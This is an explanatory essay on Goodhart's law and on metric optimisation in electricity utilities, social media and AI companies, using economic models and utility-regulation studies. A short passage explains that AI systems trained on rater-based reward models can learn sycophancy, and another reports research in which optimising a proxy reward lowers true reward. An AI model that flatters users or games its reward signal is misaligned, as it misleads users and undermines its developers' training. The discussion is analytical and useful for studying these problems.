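# Whether Markets and Institutions Optimise Narrow Metrics in Energy, Social Media and AI

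## The question, and what energy, social media and AI companies are rewarded for

A household wants electricity that is affordable, reliable and clean, but the company that owns the poles and wires usually earns its profit on the capital it has invested in equipment. California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets the percentage return that shareholders of each large utility may earn. CPUC (2025) set it at 9.98% for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in 2026, down from 10.28%, and fixed the shareholders' part of the company's capital at 52%. At those rates, a billion dollars of new substations earns the shareholders about $52 million in the first year, and less each year after that as the equipment depreciates. This calculation does not include the household's bill, its blackouts or the power plant's pollution.

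The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) does not guarantee a utility's return, and a utility that overruns its budget or mismanages a project can earn less. The commission also decides separately which projects the utility may include in the total on which it earns a return. People dispute how far such checks align the utility's interest with the household's, and they have the same dispute about other industries. Social media users want news of their friends, entertainment and a fair picture of public affairs, while the companies that run the feeds sell their attention to advertisers. Buyers of AI systems want true answers and safe tools, while developers earn fees, compete for investors and tune their systems to numerical scores.

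Critics of all three industries say that companies pursue whatever measure earns them money and neglect the rest. Defenders reply that customers can leave, that regulators and courts can step in, and that nobody has a better way to pay for these services. Energy and social media have long enough records to test the criticism and to show how often regulation, redesign and lawsuits have corrected the problems. The AI industry is much younger and earns its money differently, so it may not follow the same pattern.

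### Metrics, proxies and Goodhart's law

A metric is a measured quantity that determines the pay, rank or regulatory treatment of a firm or worker, or that guides the training of an AI system. Wider values are what people want from a technology beyond the metric, such as reliability, clean air, health, friendship or an informed public. Many metrics are proxies, or stand-ins for something harder to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores for education and step counts for health. He points out that proxies are useful because they make decisions possible when the true value is too complicated to measure. A utility's invested capital is a metric but not much of a proxy. Regulators use it because investors expect a return, not because anyone thinks it tracks good service.

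An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Someone who lives downwind of a coal plant breathes its smoke whether or not they buy its power. Externalities and poor proxies can both lead to the neglect of wider values, but they need different remedies, because even a perfect measure of customer satisfaction would leave out the harm to people downwind who aren't customers.

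Gaming is raising a metric without improving what the metric is meant to track. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats in 1902 and later offered one cent for each tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps because catchers let them live to breed, and some people farmed rats for the money. John and colleagues note that people in such schemes may simply be responding sensibly to the reward, although the word "gaming" suggests cheating.

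The general pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law originated in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the law's name to Goodhart's paper on British monetary management in the conference volume.

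Goodhart later called the remark behind his law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, according to an account reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018). Researchers have since turned it into formal models and separated several mechanisms that share the name, as Manheim and Garrabrant do in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The cautious reading is that rewarding a proxy creates pressure that pulls it away from the goal. In John and colleagues' account, the proxy drifts only where nothing counterbalances that pressure, and the drift is often partial.

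### How each industry earns its money

Electricity networks are natural monopolies because a second set of wires down the same street would be wasteful. Most American networks therefore work under rate-of-return regulation, a form of price control that lets a monopoly utility recover its costs and earn a set percentage on its invested capital. According to Ellis's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025), investor-owned monopolies deliver about 70% of US electricity on these terms, and public or customer-owned utilities deliver the rest. PG&E's percentage is ordinary. Regulators allowed electric utilities an average return of 9.84% in the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026).

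Mark Ellis, a former utility executive, regards profits at this level as unjust enrichment at customers' expense. Utilities told Utility Dive that a return below that of comparable companies would make capital more expensive and eventually raise bills. The dispute matters because utilities' incentive to build more depends on how far the allowed return exceeds what investors would have accepted. Only data on their investment can settle whether utilities actually overbuild. Companies that own power plants as well as wires have more capital on which to earn, and a spokesperson for one of them, Xcel, told Utility Dive that their higher margins should not be surprising. Some regulators have added performance-based regulation, which ties part of a utility's earnings to measured results such as fewer outages.

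Where governments have opened electricity generation to competition, as in Texas and Britain, power plants sell into a wholesale market. They earn the market price for what they produce, sometimes with a further payment for being available to generate, and their owners bear any losses. These companies profit by keeping costs low and running when prices are high. They bear a cost for pollution only where a law or carbon price imposes one.

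Social media companies mostly charge users nothing and sell advertising space in the feed. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). Advertising supplied $63.06 billion of that, or nearly 98%. Advertising revenue is the number of advertisements shown multiplied by their average price. Over the year, the number rose 10% and the price rose 14%. Revenue therefore depends on more than attention, since an advertisement that sells more goods also earns more. Still, time in the feed makes room for advertisements, and companies closely track engagement, which is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent.

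The key metrics in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, are daily active people and average revenue per person. Neither measures whether people benefit from their visits. Meta (2025) told investors that its recommendation systems were delivering "higher quality and more relevant content", and that people had spent 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads as a result. This treats time spent as a proxy for quality. The proxy may be fair, but it may also miss a difference between what people do and their stated preference, meaning what they say they want when asked. A company does not have to maximise revenue every quarter. Meta (2026) warns shareholders that it puts the user experience, but also growth and engagement, ahead of short-term financial results.

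AI developers have more varied sources of revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earns roughly 80% of its revenue from businesses, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Its largest source of revenue is a fee per token (a short fragment of text), and individuals can subscribe for between $20 and $200 a month, as InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes. A fee per token rewards the developer for heavy use, whereas under a flat subscription each extra question costs the developer money, and revenue depends on customers renewing. Google and Microsoft also place advertising beside AI-generated answers, which is the same business model social media uses.

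AI companies also receive rewards from investors and rankings that do not depend on current customers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so investors' expectations matter greatly to the company alongside its sales. Public leaderboards rank models by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. A high rank earns no money directly, but it can attract customers, staff and capital.

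AI developers also use metrics to train their products. They often train a reward model to predict how human raters would judge an answer, then use its scores to train another model. If raters like agreement, that second model may learn sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This can happen even when the company has no commercial motive for it, so what the training rewards and what earns the company revenue need separate evidence.

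### Three claims that need separate evidence

The criticism of these industries combines three claims. The incentive claim is that firms and institutions direct their effort toward the metric. The divergence claim is that this effort serves the wider values less well than a feasible alternative would. The persistence claim is that markets, regulators, courts and designers fail to correct the damage promptly.

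A network company might earn a bonus for reducing the average number of minutes its customers spend without power each year. If it trims trees and replaces old cables to win the bonus, the incentive claim holds but the divergence claim fails, because customers wanted those improvements. If it instead sends every repair crew to dense city streets, where each repaired line improves the average most, and leaves villages without power for days, the divergence claim holds too. The persistence claim fails if the regulator spots the long waits in the first year's figures and adds a penalty that ends them.

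Real corrections are usually messier. The officials in Hanoi switched from paying for whole rats to paying for tails, but people gamed that too, and the officials eventually ended the bounty. Breeders then released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged. Withdrawing a bad metric doesn't necessarily repair the damage it caused, and the persistence claim is about the damage.

The incentive claim would be doubtful if behaviour stayed the same when the reward changed, for example if regulators cut the allowed return and utilities kept investing at the same pace. Evidence that people do no better, by their own account or by outside measures, under another arrangement that a company could really run would count against the divergence claim. A single bad outcome does not establish divergence, since the alternative might have produced it too.

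The persistence claim would fail if corrections usually arrived before the harm grew large or irreversible, and then lasted. There is no agreed deadline, since ten years may be soon enough to fix a slightly inflated bill but far too late to prevent a death. Goodhart saw one reason to expect delay: authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so. But harm can also become expensive for the company that causes it. Meta booked $2.40 billion in charges for legal proceedings in the second quarter of 2026. Charges that large give a company a reason to change its product, but they don't show that it has changed it.

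### What a fair comparison requires

Any metric looks bad compared with an ideal. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz objected to judging flawed existing arrangements against a perfect norm, which he called the nirvana approach. He wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his argument. The nirvana approach can lead people to assume that the alternative is better, that it comes free, or that people would behave differently under it. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) also discusses these three fallacies. A critic of utility returns, for instance, has to say who else would finance the wires, at what cost, and whether managers would find something to game in the new scheme.

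A numerical example from Neth shows that whether optimising a proxy counts as harmful depends on what the result is compared with. Total value is the sum of happiness and beauty, *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best attainable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A planner who can measure only happiness raises it to about 4.25 and lets beauty fall to zero, for a total of 4.25. This does harm if both quantities started at 3, for a total of 6, but some good if both started at 2, for a total of 4.

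If a rule prevents beauty from falling below its starting level of 2, happiness can reach 4 and the total 6. Optimising the proxy alone is better than doing nothing, but much worse than optimising it with this floor under beauty. The floor is feasible only if somebody can tell when beauty has fallen below 2, however, and the proxy was used because beauty is difficult to measure. In much of the disagreement about divergence in energy and social media, the parties similarly agree that the metric leaves something out but disagree about whether anyone could include it.

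Each kind of evidence has limits. A formal model can show that damage follows from stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Statistical studies of many companies can link behaviour to reward, although companies under different rules usually differ in other ways too. Inquiries into single cases can trace a decision through documents and testimony, but investigators are called in after failures, so these cases don't show how often things go well. Randomised experiments are the best guide to cause and effect, but changing some people's feeds for a few weeks leaves the rest of the network and the company's business as they were. Evaluations of reforms bear most directly on persistence, though an improvement after a reform may have had other causes. With AI systems, researchers can set both the proxy and the true goal and repeat the training at will, but in conditions simpler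 than commercial development. Observation of AI companies covers commercial development itself, but the record is short and much of it comes from the companies.

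## Economic and mathematical models of rewarding a proxy

### Paying for one task out of two

In early economic models of incentive pay, the employee has a single task. The employer cannot see how hard the employee works, only a result that depends on both effort and luck. Paying for the result encourages effort but makes the employee's income depend on luck, and most people want compensation for that risk. The best commission balances the extra effort against the extra risk. Where luck plays no part, the employee should receive the full value of every extra unit of output. These models did not fit well with the fact that most employees receive fixed pay, even in jobs where the employer can measure output well.

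Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained the puzzle with a model in which an employee has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the main version, the strain of working depends only on total hours, so time spent on one task makes time on another more tiresome. They also assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so an employee on a fixed wage will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and is happy to divide them as the employer asks.

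Suppose an employee is willing to work 10 hours without extra pay, and the employer asks for 5 hours of measured work and 5 of unmeasured work. The employer then introduces a bonus for measured work. Every hour of unmeasured work now means giving up a bonus, so the employee stops doing it. The bonus also makes 2 more hours worthwhile, so the employee spends 12 hours on measured work. The table shows the value to the employer under two assumptions about how the two kinds of work combine.

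| | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value if it is the square root of the product of the hours | Value if it is measured hours plus half of unmeasured hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Bonus on measured work | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The employee responds to the bonus the same way under both assumptions, so the incentive claim holds in both. The divergence claim holds only under the square root, where each kind of work is essential. For example, a builder who finishes a kitchen on schedule but leaves the wiring unsafe has delivered little of value. Under the sum, measured work can make up for lost unmeasured work.

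The sum somewhat overstates the benefit of the bonus. The employer could have asked for 10 hours of measured work on the fixed wage and received a value of 10, so the bonus adds only 2, and it must compensate the employee for 2 hours they would rather not work. If each unmeasured hour were worth more than 1.4 measured hours, the bonus would reduce the total, even though one kind of work could replace the other.

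Holmström and Milgrom prove a general version of the square-root result. If a job is worth nothing without its unmeasured work, and measured and unmeasured work draw on the same hours, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, because the work is more standardised and the buyer can check the quality as well as the date. They concede that another plausible explanation is that homeowners often change the design midway, which makes a deadline meaningless.

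In most jobs the tasks compete only partly. Suppose the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. If the employee does some of both, the best commission on the measured task is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work and *B*₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which extra unmeasured work becomes more tiresome as the employee does more measured and more unmeasured work, respectively. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces. If an hour of measured work is worth $10 and displaces 0.4 of an hour of unmeasured work worth $15 an hour, the best commission is $4. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the best commission is minus $2, so the employer would do best to discourage the measured task slightly.

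The ratio can also be negative, because work on one task can make another easier. Holmström and Milgrom discuss paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills tested. If teaching basic skills instead made the harder ones easier to teach, the best commission would be higher than the value of the basic skills alone. Whether a metric crowds out wider values or promotes them therefore depends on facts about the work that cannot be derived from theory.

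### Manipulation, and who can weaken the reward

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a variant of the model in which a single measure adds together useful effort and worthless manipulation. For example, if each unit of useful effort is worth 1 and each kind of effort costs the employee half the square of its amount, a commission of *α* brings *α* units of each. The value created, minus the cost of both, is *α* − *α*².

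The result is zero with no commission and also with a full commission of 1, where the cost of manipulation cancels the whole gain. The best commission is one half, which yields 0.25, whereas a measure that counted only useful effort could yield 0.5. A weak reward for a bad measure is therefore better than a strong reward or none, even though the employer is partly paying for manipulation.

Holmström's examples include Atlanta's public schools, where test-based incentives backfired. An investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools, and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers. Holmström also suspects that pressure on BP's exploration arm for measurable results compromised safety before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, although he acknowledges that the spill has been explained in many ways. These cases show that the mechanism occurs, but not how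 often employers reward a partial measure without trouble.

Holmström argues that an employer who wants more of some work that is hard to measure can either pay for it directly, however poor the measure, or reduce the reward for the work that competes with it. Both options assume that whoever sets the pay cares about all the tasks. A utility regulator is roughly in that position, since it can lower the return on capital or add a payment for reliability. Social media companies, by contrast, get their reward for attention from advertisers, who are not trying to buy friendship or an informed public and have little reason to pay less for attention in order to protect either.

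Ownership also affects incentives. When Holmström and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the company at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus on sales or profit. The model explains this difference by who owns the restaurant's long-term value. Franchisees lose some of that value if they neglect the restaurant, so they have a reason to look after it as well as a strong incentive to sell. A salaried manager with the same incentive to sell would have less reason to look after it. By the same reasoning, a power company has an incentive to protect its equipment and reputation, but less incentive to avoid polluting the air downwind, which it doesn't own.

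### Selecting by an imperfect score

People also use metrics to choose among things that don't respond to rewards, such as posts for a feed or versions of a computer program. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model this kind of choice with the equation

*M* = *G* + *ξ*.

The goal, *G*, is the true worth of an option, *M* is the metric, and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. The model describes what happens to *G* when we optimise harder by accepting only options with a higher *M*.

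Let *G* and *ξ* be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among options that score 4, *G* and *ξ* must add up to 4. Since both have the same distribution, each is 2 on average. The same reasoning applies at every score, so on average half of any gain in *M* is a gain in *G*.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the model to cases where the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other. If both are normal, the real share of a gain is

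(Var(*G*) + Cov(*G*, *ξ*)) / Var(*M*),

where the variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity is spread and the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities move together. Equal variances and no covariance give one half, as before. If the discrepancy has four times the variance of the goal, the share drops to one fifth. The share doesn't change as the score rises, so a proxy that has any positive relationship with the goal to begin with never turns harmful in this setting, however hard people optimise it.

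That reassurance depends on errors following a bell curve, where very large errors are extremely rare. They are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions, such as power laws. Suppose that true worth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. To pass a given threshold, an option worth 1 needs an error one unit smaller than an option worth 0 does. The next table shows how many times more likely the option worth 1 is to pass.

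| Distribution of the discrepancy | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 110 | about 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to *ξ*^−3.5, smallest value 1 | 1.7 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold removes nearly everything except the best options. With exponential errors, good options keep the same advantage as the threshold rises, so the average worth of the options that pass levels off, at 0.58 in this example. With power-law errors, the advantage fades as the threshold rises, because at least 99 points of a score of 100 come from error, and an error of 99 is hardly more common than an error of 100. The options that pass are then almost a random sample, with an average worth of about 0.5, the same as without selection.

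Selection can still help before it reaches that point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case with power-law errors whose spread is only 1/256 of the goal's. As the threshold rises, the expected goal first improves, because ordinary errors are too small to hide which options are better. Once the threshold is too high for even a good option to pass with an ordinary error, only options with unusually large errors pass, and the expected goal falls back to where it began. Over part of this range, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the options that pass, because weaker options need larger errors to pass, and larger power-law errors tend to overshoot the threshold by more.

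For discrepancies of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that accepting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive, even when the correlation between metric and goal is 0.99. If true worth has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, however, the very highest scores mostly reflect true worth, and the metric becomes more reliable as selection becomes stricter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify the outcomes by what happens to the goal as the threshold rises without limit. In the benign case, the correlation between metric and goal among the accepted options shrinks to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum. The correlation shrinks because the accepted options have almost the same score, so the score no longer helps to rank them. This happens with normal distributions in which the goal varies more than the discrepancy. In the weak case, the goal stays below its maximum, as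 with the exponential errors above, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" for any negative correlation among top scorers, which covers the power-law example. Under the later definitions that example is weak, because over-optimising only removes the benefit of selection.

The discrepancy between the proxy and the goal usually has to depend on the goal for optimisation to leave people worse off than no selection. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the options with the least true value tend to have the largest errors. With one choice of parameters, a threshold of 20 reduces the expected goal from 1 to about 0.0025. A social media feed would resemble this example if the posts that served readers worst were the most likely to attract enormous engagement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited when the goal has no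 lower limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation system. Each item of content is a number, and users are more satisfied when it is close to what they currently want, which drifts toward what they have already consumed. The designers' measure of satisfaction uses the users' original taste but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, this measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The algorithm that did best on the measure gave users a satisfaction score of 986, while the best candidate for users scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive but not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show why testing on past data can mislead a company whose product changes its users.

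Researchers disagree about which case to expect in practice. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. On their argument, the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks a discrepancy is harmless. The theorems don't settle where that burden belongs, because they describe the consequences of each kind of discrepancy but not how often it occurs.

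Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, where they knew both the proxy and the true reward. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder, a pattern that other researchers have found in language models trained on a reward model. The figure depends on which environments and proxies they sampled, so it cannot be applied to companies, but it is evidence against the idea that optimising a proxy always causes harm. Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall.

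### How profit steers research

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models how profit steers research when some technologies harm outsiders. A fixed number of scientists choose between two technologies, such as clean and dirty energy. Inventors earn the profit on the machines they invent, so scientists move between the fields until both pay equally well. Acemoglu compares this outcome with how a social planner would allocate the same scientists, counting the full benefit to consumers and subtracting the harm from pollution.

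The two allocations differ partly because the planner counts the externality, which the scientists ignore. They also differ because of the markup, the percentage by which a product's price exceeds its production cost. A higher markup makes an invention more profitable without making it correspondingly more useful, so fields with high markups attract too many scientists. Acemoglu estimates markups of 170% for companies that specialise in curing disease and 46% for those that specialise in preventing it. That difference alone makes the planner's ratio of curative to preventive technology 0.43 to 0.45 times the market's.

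For energy, Acemoglu assumes equal markups, which leaves only the externality. The planner's ratio of dirty to clean technology, divided by the market's ratio, is then

(1 − *τ*)^(*σ* / (1 − *δσ*)).

*τ* is the damage from dirty technology as a fraction of what it contributes to output. *σ* reflects how easily the economy can substitute one technology for the other, and *δ* reflects how much past discoveries in a field make further discoveries there easier.

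Acemoglu takes the worldwide damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide to be $185, of which about $26 falls on the United States. For American damage alone, *τ* is 0.13. With *σ* at 2.73 and *δ* at 0.19, which he estimates from changes over five-year periods, the exponent is about 5.8 and the ratio is 0.44. Estimates from ten-year periods give 0.57. The planner would want roughly half as much dirty technology relative to clean as the market produces. Damage of 13% leads to such a large correction because research responds strongly to rewards and because each discovery makes the next one in the same field easier. For worldwide damage, *τ* is 0.94 and the ratio is practically zero, so the planner would end almost all research on fossil fuels.

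These inputs are rough. Acemoglu estimates *σ* and *δ* from the patents of 3,412 firms between 1986 and 2005. Aghion and co-authors had collected this data to study clean and dirty car technology, but he applies the estimates to energy in general. He assumes equal markups because he could identify too few clean energy companies for a stable estimate. His value for *τ* is deliberately a lower bound. Other specifications, still counting only American damage, give ratios between 0.37 and 0.74, and he urges "ample caution" in reading the results. The direction of the distortion is more certain than its size, although higher markups in clean energy would offset some of it.

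The estimated welfare loss is 2 to 3% of consumption when only American damage counts, which is smaller than the distortion might suggest. Acemoglu also accepts that governments could direct research worse than markets do, but answers that officials can correct for a measured externality without picking winning technologies. They wouldn't have to choose between companies, but they would still have to decide whose damage counts, and in his figures that decision changes the answer from half to zero. Demsetz's objection to comparing markets with an ideal also applies here, because the planner in the model moves scientists at no cost and faces no lobbying.

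### When a proxy is still the best choice

Proxies let people make decisions when nobody can measure the true value. Neth suggests weighing that advantage by comparing the value lost by using the proxy with the value that finding and pursuing the true goal would use up. In his example of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness alone fell 2.39 short of the best attainable total. If taking proper account of beauty would use up more than 2.39, the planner should maximise happiness and accept the loss.

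Neth still concludes that maximising a proxy without limit is usually a mistake. He starts from a theorem by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If resources are limited and getting more of any good thing uses some of them up, maximising a proxy drives everything it omits to its lowest possible level. For example, a university department that maximised its number of publications would end up publishing trivial variations on the same paper.

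Driving the omitted things to their minimum may still leave the world better than it started, if the minimum is tolerable and the gains are large. Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if something the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every attainable world in which it is at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, full optimisation must end in a loss. Neth finds the condition plausible for most things people care about, because he thinks the existing state of the world is usually at least somewhat balanced. The theorem describes only the end point, so optimising a proxy may do good for a long time first.

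So institutions can still use a proxy in moderation. Neth's preferred remedy is to optimise until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving, not a full measure of value. He also considers using several proxies at once, which helps unless they all miss the same thing. His main doubt about stopping early is that institutions may have legal or organisational reasons to continue. A company whose revenue still rises with the metric also has a commercial reason, so in practice the case for proxies depends heavily on whether institutions keep optimising after things start to get worse.

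### When the models predict harm

In all of these models, rewarding a metric does harm only when raising it takes time, money or attention away from something valuable, or leaves people whom the metric ignores worse off. A utility's investment doesn't always do either, because a new cable can both earn a return and prevent blackouts. Where there is a conflict, the damage depends on whether gains in the metric can make up for what is lost. It is worst where the neglected value is essential, and where the people who lose are not the ones who gain, as with unpriced pollution.

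Choosing by score does harm under more specific conditions. The highest scores must come mainly from error, and people end up worse off than with no selection only if the worst options generally have the largest errors. Social media engagement could meet these conditions, since a few posts spread enormously, but confirming this would require data on which posts those are. A modest reward for a flawed metric is often better than none, so the models predict lasting harm mainly where competition or regulation keeps the reward strong after the damage has begun.

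## Statistical studies of electricity companies and car makers

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that rate-of-return regulation gives a utility a reason to own more capital than it needs. Economists have since looked for this Averch–Johnson effect in company data, and they still disagree about how much it matters. A utility usually has to buy real equipment to increase the capital on which it earns a return, but under Europe's carbon rules a car maker could improve its official fuel rating without improving the car.

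### The Averch–Johnson argument

Suppose a regulator allows a utility to earn 10% a year on its capital, but investors would accept 7% because they could earn that elsewhere at similar risk. The 7% is the utility's cost of capital. Leaving depreciation aside, $100 million of equipment brings in $10 million a year. Investors need $7 million of that to keep their money in the company, and the other $3 million is surplus. Every further $100 million of equipment adds another $3 million of surplus a year.

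Suppose demand in a growing suburb will soon exceed what its lines can carry. The utility could build a $100 million substation or pay local businesses $5 million a year to use less power at peak times. Assume the regulator lets the utility recover these payments from customers, but without a profit.

| Per year | Substation | Payments to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | $7 million | $5 million |
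| Charge to customers | $10 million | $5 million |
| Surplus for shareholders | $3 million | $0 |

The payments solve the problem more cheaply, but shareholders earn more from the substation. The substation costs customers $5 million a year more than the payments, of which $2 million is waste and $3 million is a transfer to shareholders. If the regulator cut the allowed return to 7%, the transfer would disappear and the utility would have no reason to prefer the substation. At 6%, the utility would lose $1 million a year by building it, and might not build one even where nothing else would work.

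Averch and Johnson's model has a monopolist choosing its capital and labour under a cap on its rate of return. The company keeps adding capital until the last dollar of it brings in a yearly return of only

*r* − (*s* − *r*) × *λ* / (1 − *λ*).

Here *r* is the cost of capital and *s* is the allowed return. *λ*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it earn one more dollar. With the percentages above and a *λ* of 0.25, the company keeps adding capital until the last dollar brings in only 6 cents a year, although that dollar costs 7 cents. It eventually stops because customers will pay only so much for power. Real regulators can also refuse to count equipment they consider unnecessary, but the model leaves this out.

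### How far allowed returns exceed the cost of capital

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, estimated the return that shareholders in American electricity and gas utilities require, which cannot be observed directly, and compared it with the return regulators allowed. They used about 3,600 rate cases from 1980 to 2022. In a rate case, a state regulator reviews a utility's costs, sets its allowed return and fixes the prices its customers pay. Utilities borrow about half of their capital, and the interest on that half is easy to check, so disputes between companies and regulators are mainly about the return on the other half, the shareholders' equity. Electric utilities asked for an average return on equity of 13.2% over the period, and regulators approved 12.3%.

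Dunkle Werner and Jarvis mainly rely on the capital asset pricing model, which regulators also use. It puts the required return on equity at

risk-free rate + *β* × market risk premium.

The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general over safe government bonds, and *β* measures how strongly one company's shares move with the market. If bonds pay 4%, the premium is 5 percentage points and *β* is 0.6, shareholders require a 7% return. If *β* is 0.9, they require 8.5%. Utilities and consumer groups present such calculations at the same hearing and reach very different answers because they choose different inputs.

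With the central inputs, allowed returns have generally exceeded the returns shareholders require by 2 to 5 percentage points since the late 1990s. Inputs that favour the utilities reduce the gap to between 0.5 and 2 points. The gap is between zero and one point under a benchmark even more favourable to them, which assumes that required returns move only half as far as government bond yields, roughly as an updating formula in Vermont does.

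Other comparisons suggest a larger gap. Over the past three decades, American regulators have allowed returns up to 4 percentage points higher than British regulators have, and British utilities have still attracted enough investment, although Dunkle Werner and Jarvis caution that the British figure need not be right for America. Ellis, the former utility executive, infers a gap of several points from share prices, since investors who pay well over a dollar for each dollar of a utility's book equity would presumably accept a lower return. The size of the gap is therefore much less certain than its existence.

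Part of a regulator's job is to close this gap, so its persistence needs explaining. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that allowed returns rise faster after bond yields increase than they fall after yields decrease, although in both cases they eventually move by about half as much as yields. Utilities have some control over this because they can generally choose when to open a new case, and they have a strong incentive to open one when their costs rise but little incentive when their costs fall.

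The gap is about 0.14 points wider for each additional year that a rate case's terms stay in force. Part of that link may be mechanical, since interest rates fell for most of the period and a return left unchanged for longer would drift further above them. But a utility that benefits from the drift has no reason to end it. Regulators also approve whole-number returns surprisingly often, which suggests that they rely more on rules of thumb than on precise calculation. Approved returns were about 0.3 points lower in cases that went to a full ruling than in cases that settled, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

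### Whether a higher return leads to more capital

To find out whether utilities act on the gap, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compared each utility with itself over time. They took the change in its gap from one rate case to the next and set it against the change in its capital:

change in log(capital) = *α* × change in gap + time effect + error.

The time effect removes the influence of events that affected all utilities at once, such as a recession. Using changes rather than levels removes permanent differences between utilities, such as mountainous terrain that requires more wire per customer. The regression then tests whether a utility whose return became unusually generous also accumulated an unusual amount of capital.

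Across 1,298 rate cases, *α* was 0.034, so an extra percentage point of return was associated with about 3.4% more capital. The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 1% to 6%. Total operating costs, on which utilities earn no such return, did not rise measurably. The increase in capital was clearest in local distribution grids. The estimates for power plants and long-distance transmission lines were also positive, but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

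The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2022) calculated that an extra point raised new investment by about 5% and that consumers could be overpaying by $2–20 billion a year. Their 2024 version reported an effect of 2–4% and an average overpayment of $6 billion. The 2025 version reported 3–4% and $7 billion, and the article published in the *Journal of Public Economics* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) reported 2–4% and $7 billion.

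The old and new figures do not measure exactly the same things. The 5% applied to the additions to capital that regulators approved, while the newest percentages apply to all the capital a utility owns. The $2–20 billion described the position by 2020, while the $7 billion is an average over three decades. In 2022 Dunkle Werner and Jarvis treated the timing and length of rate cases as a source of accidental variation in the gap. They have since abandoned this approach, which is hard to reconcile with their later evidence that utilities choose the timing to suit themselves.

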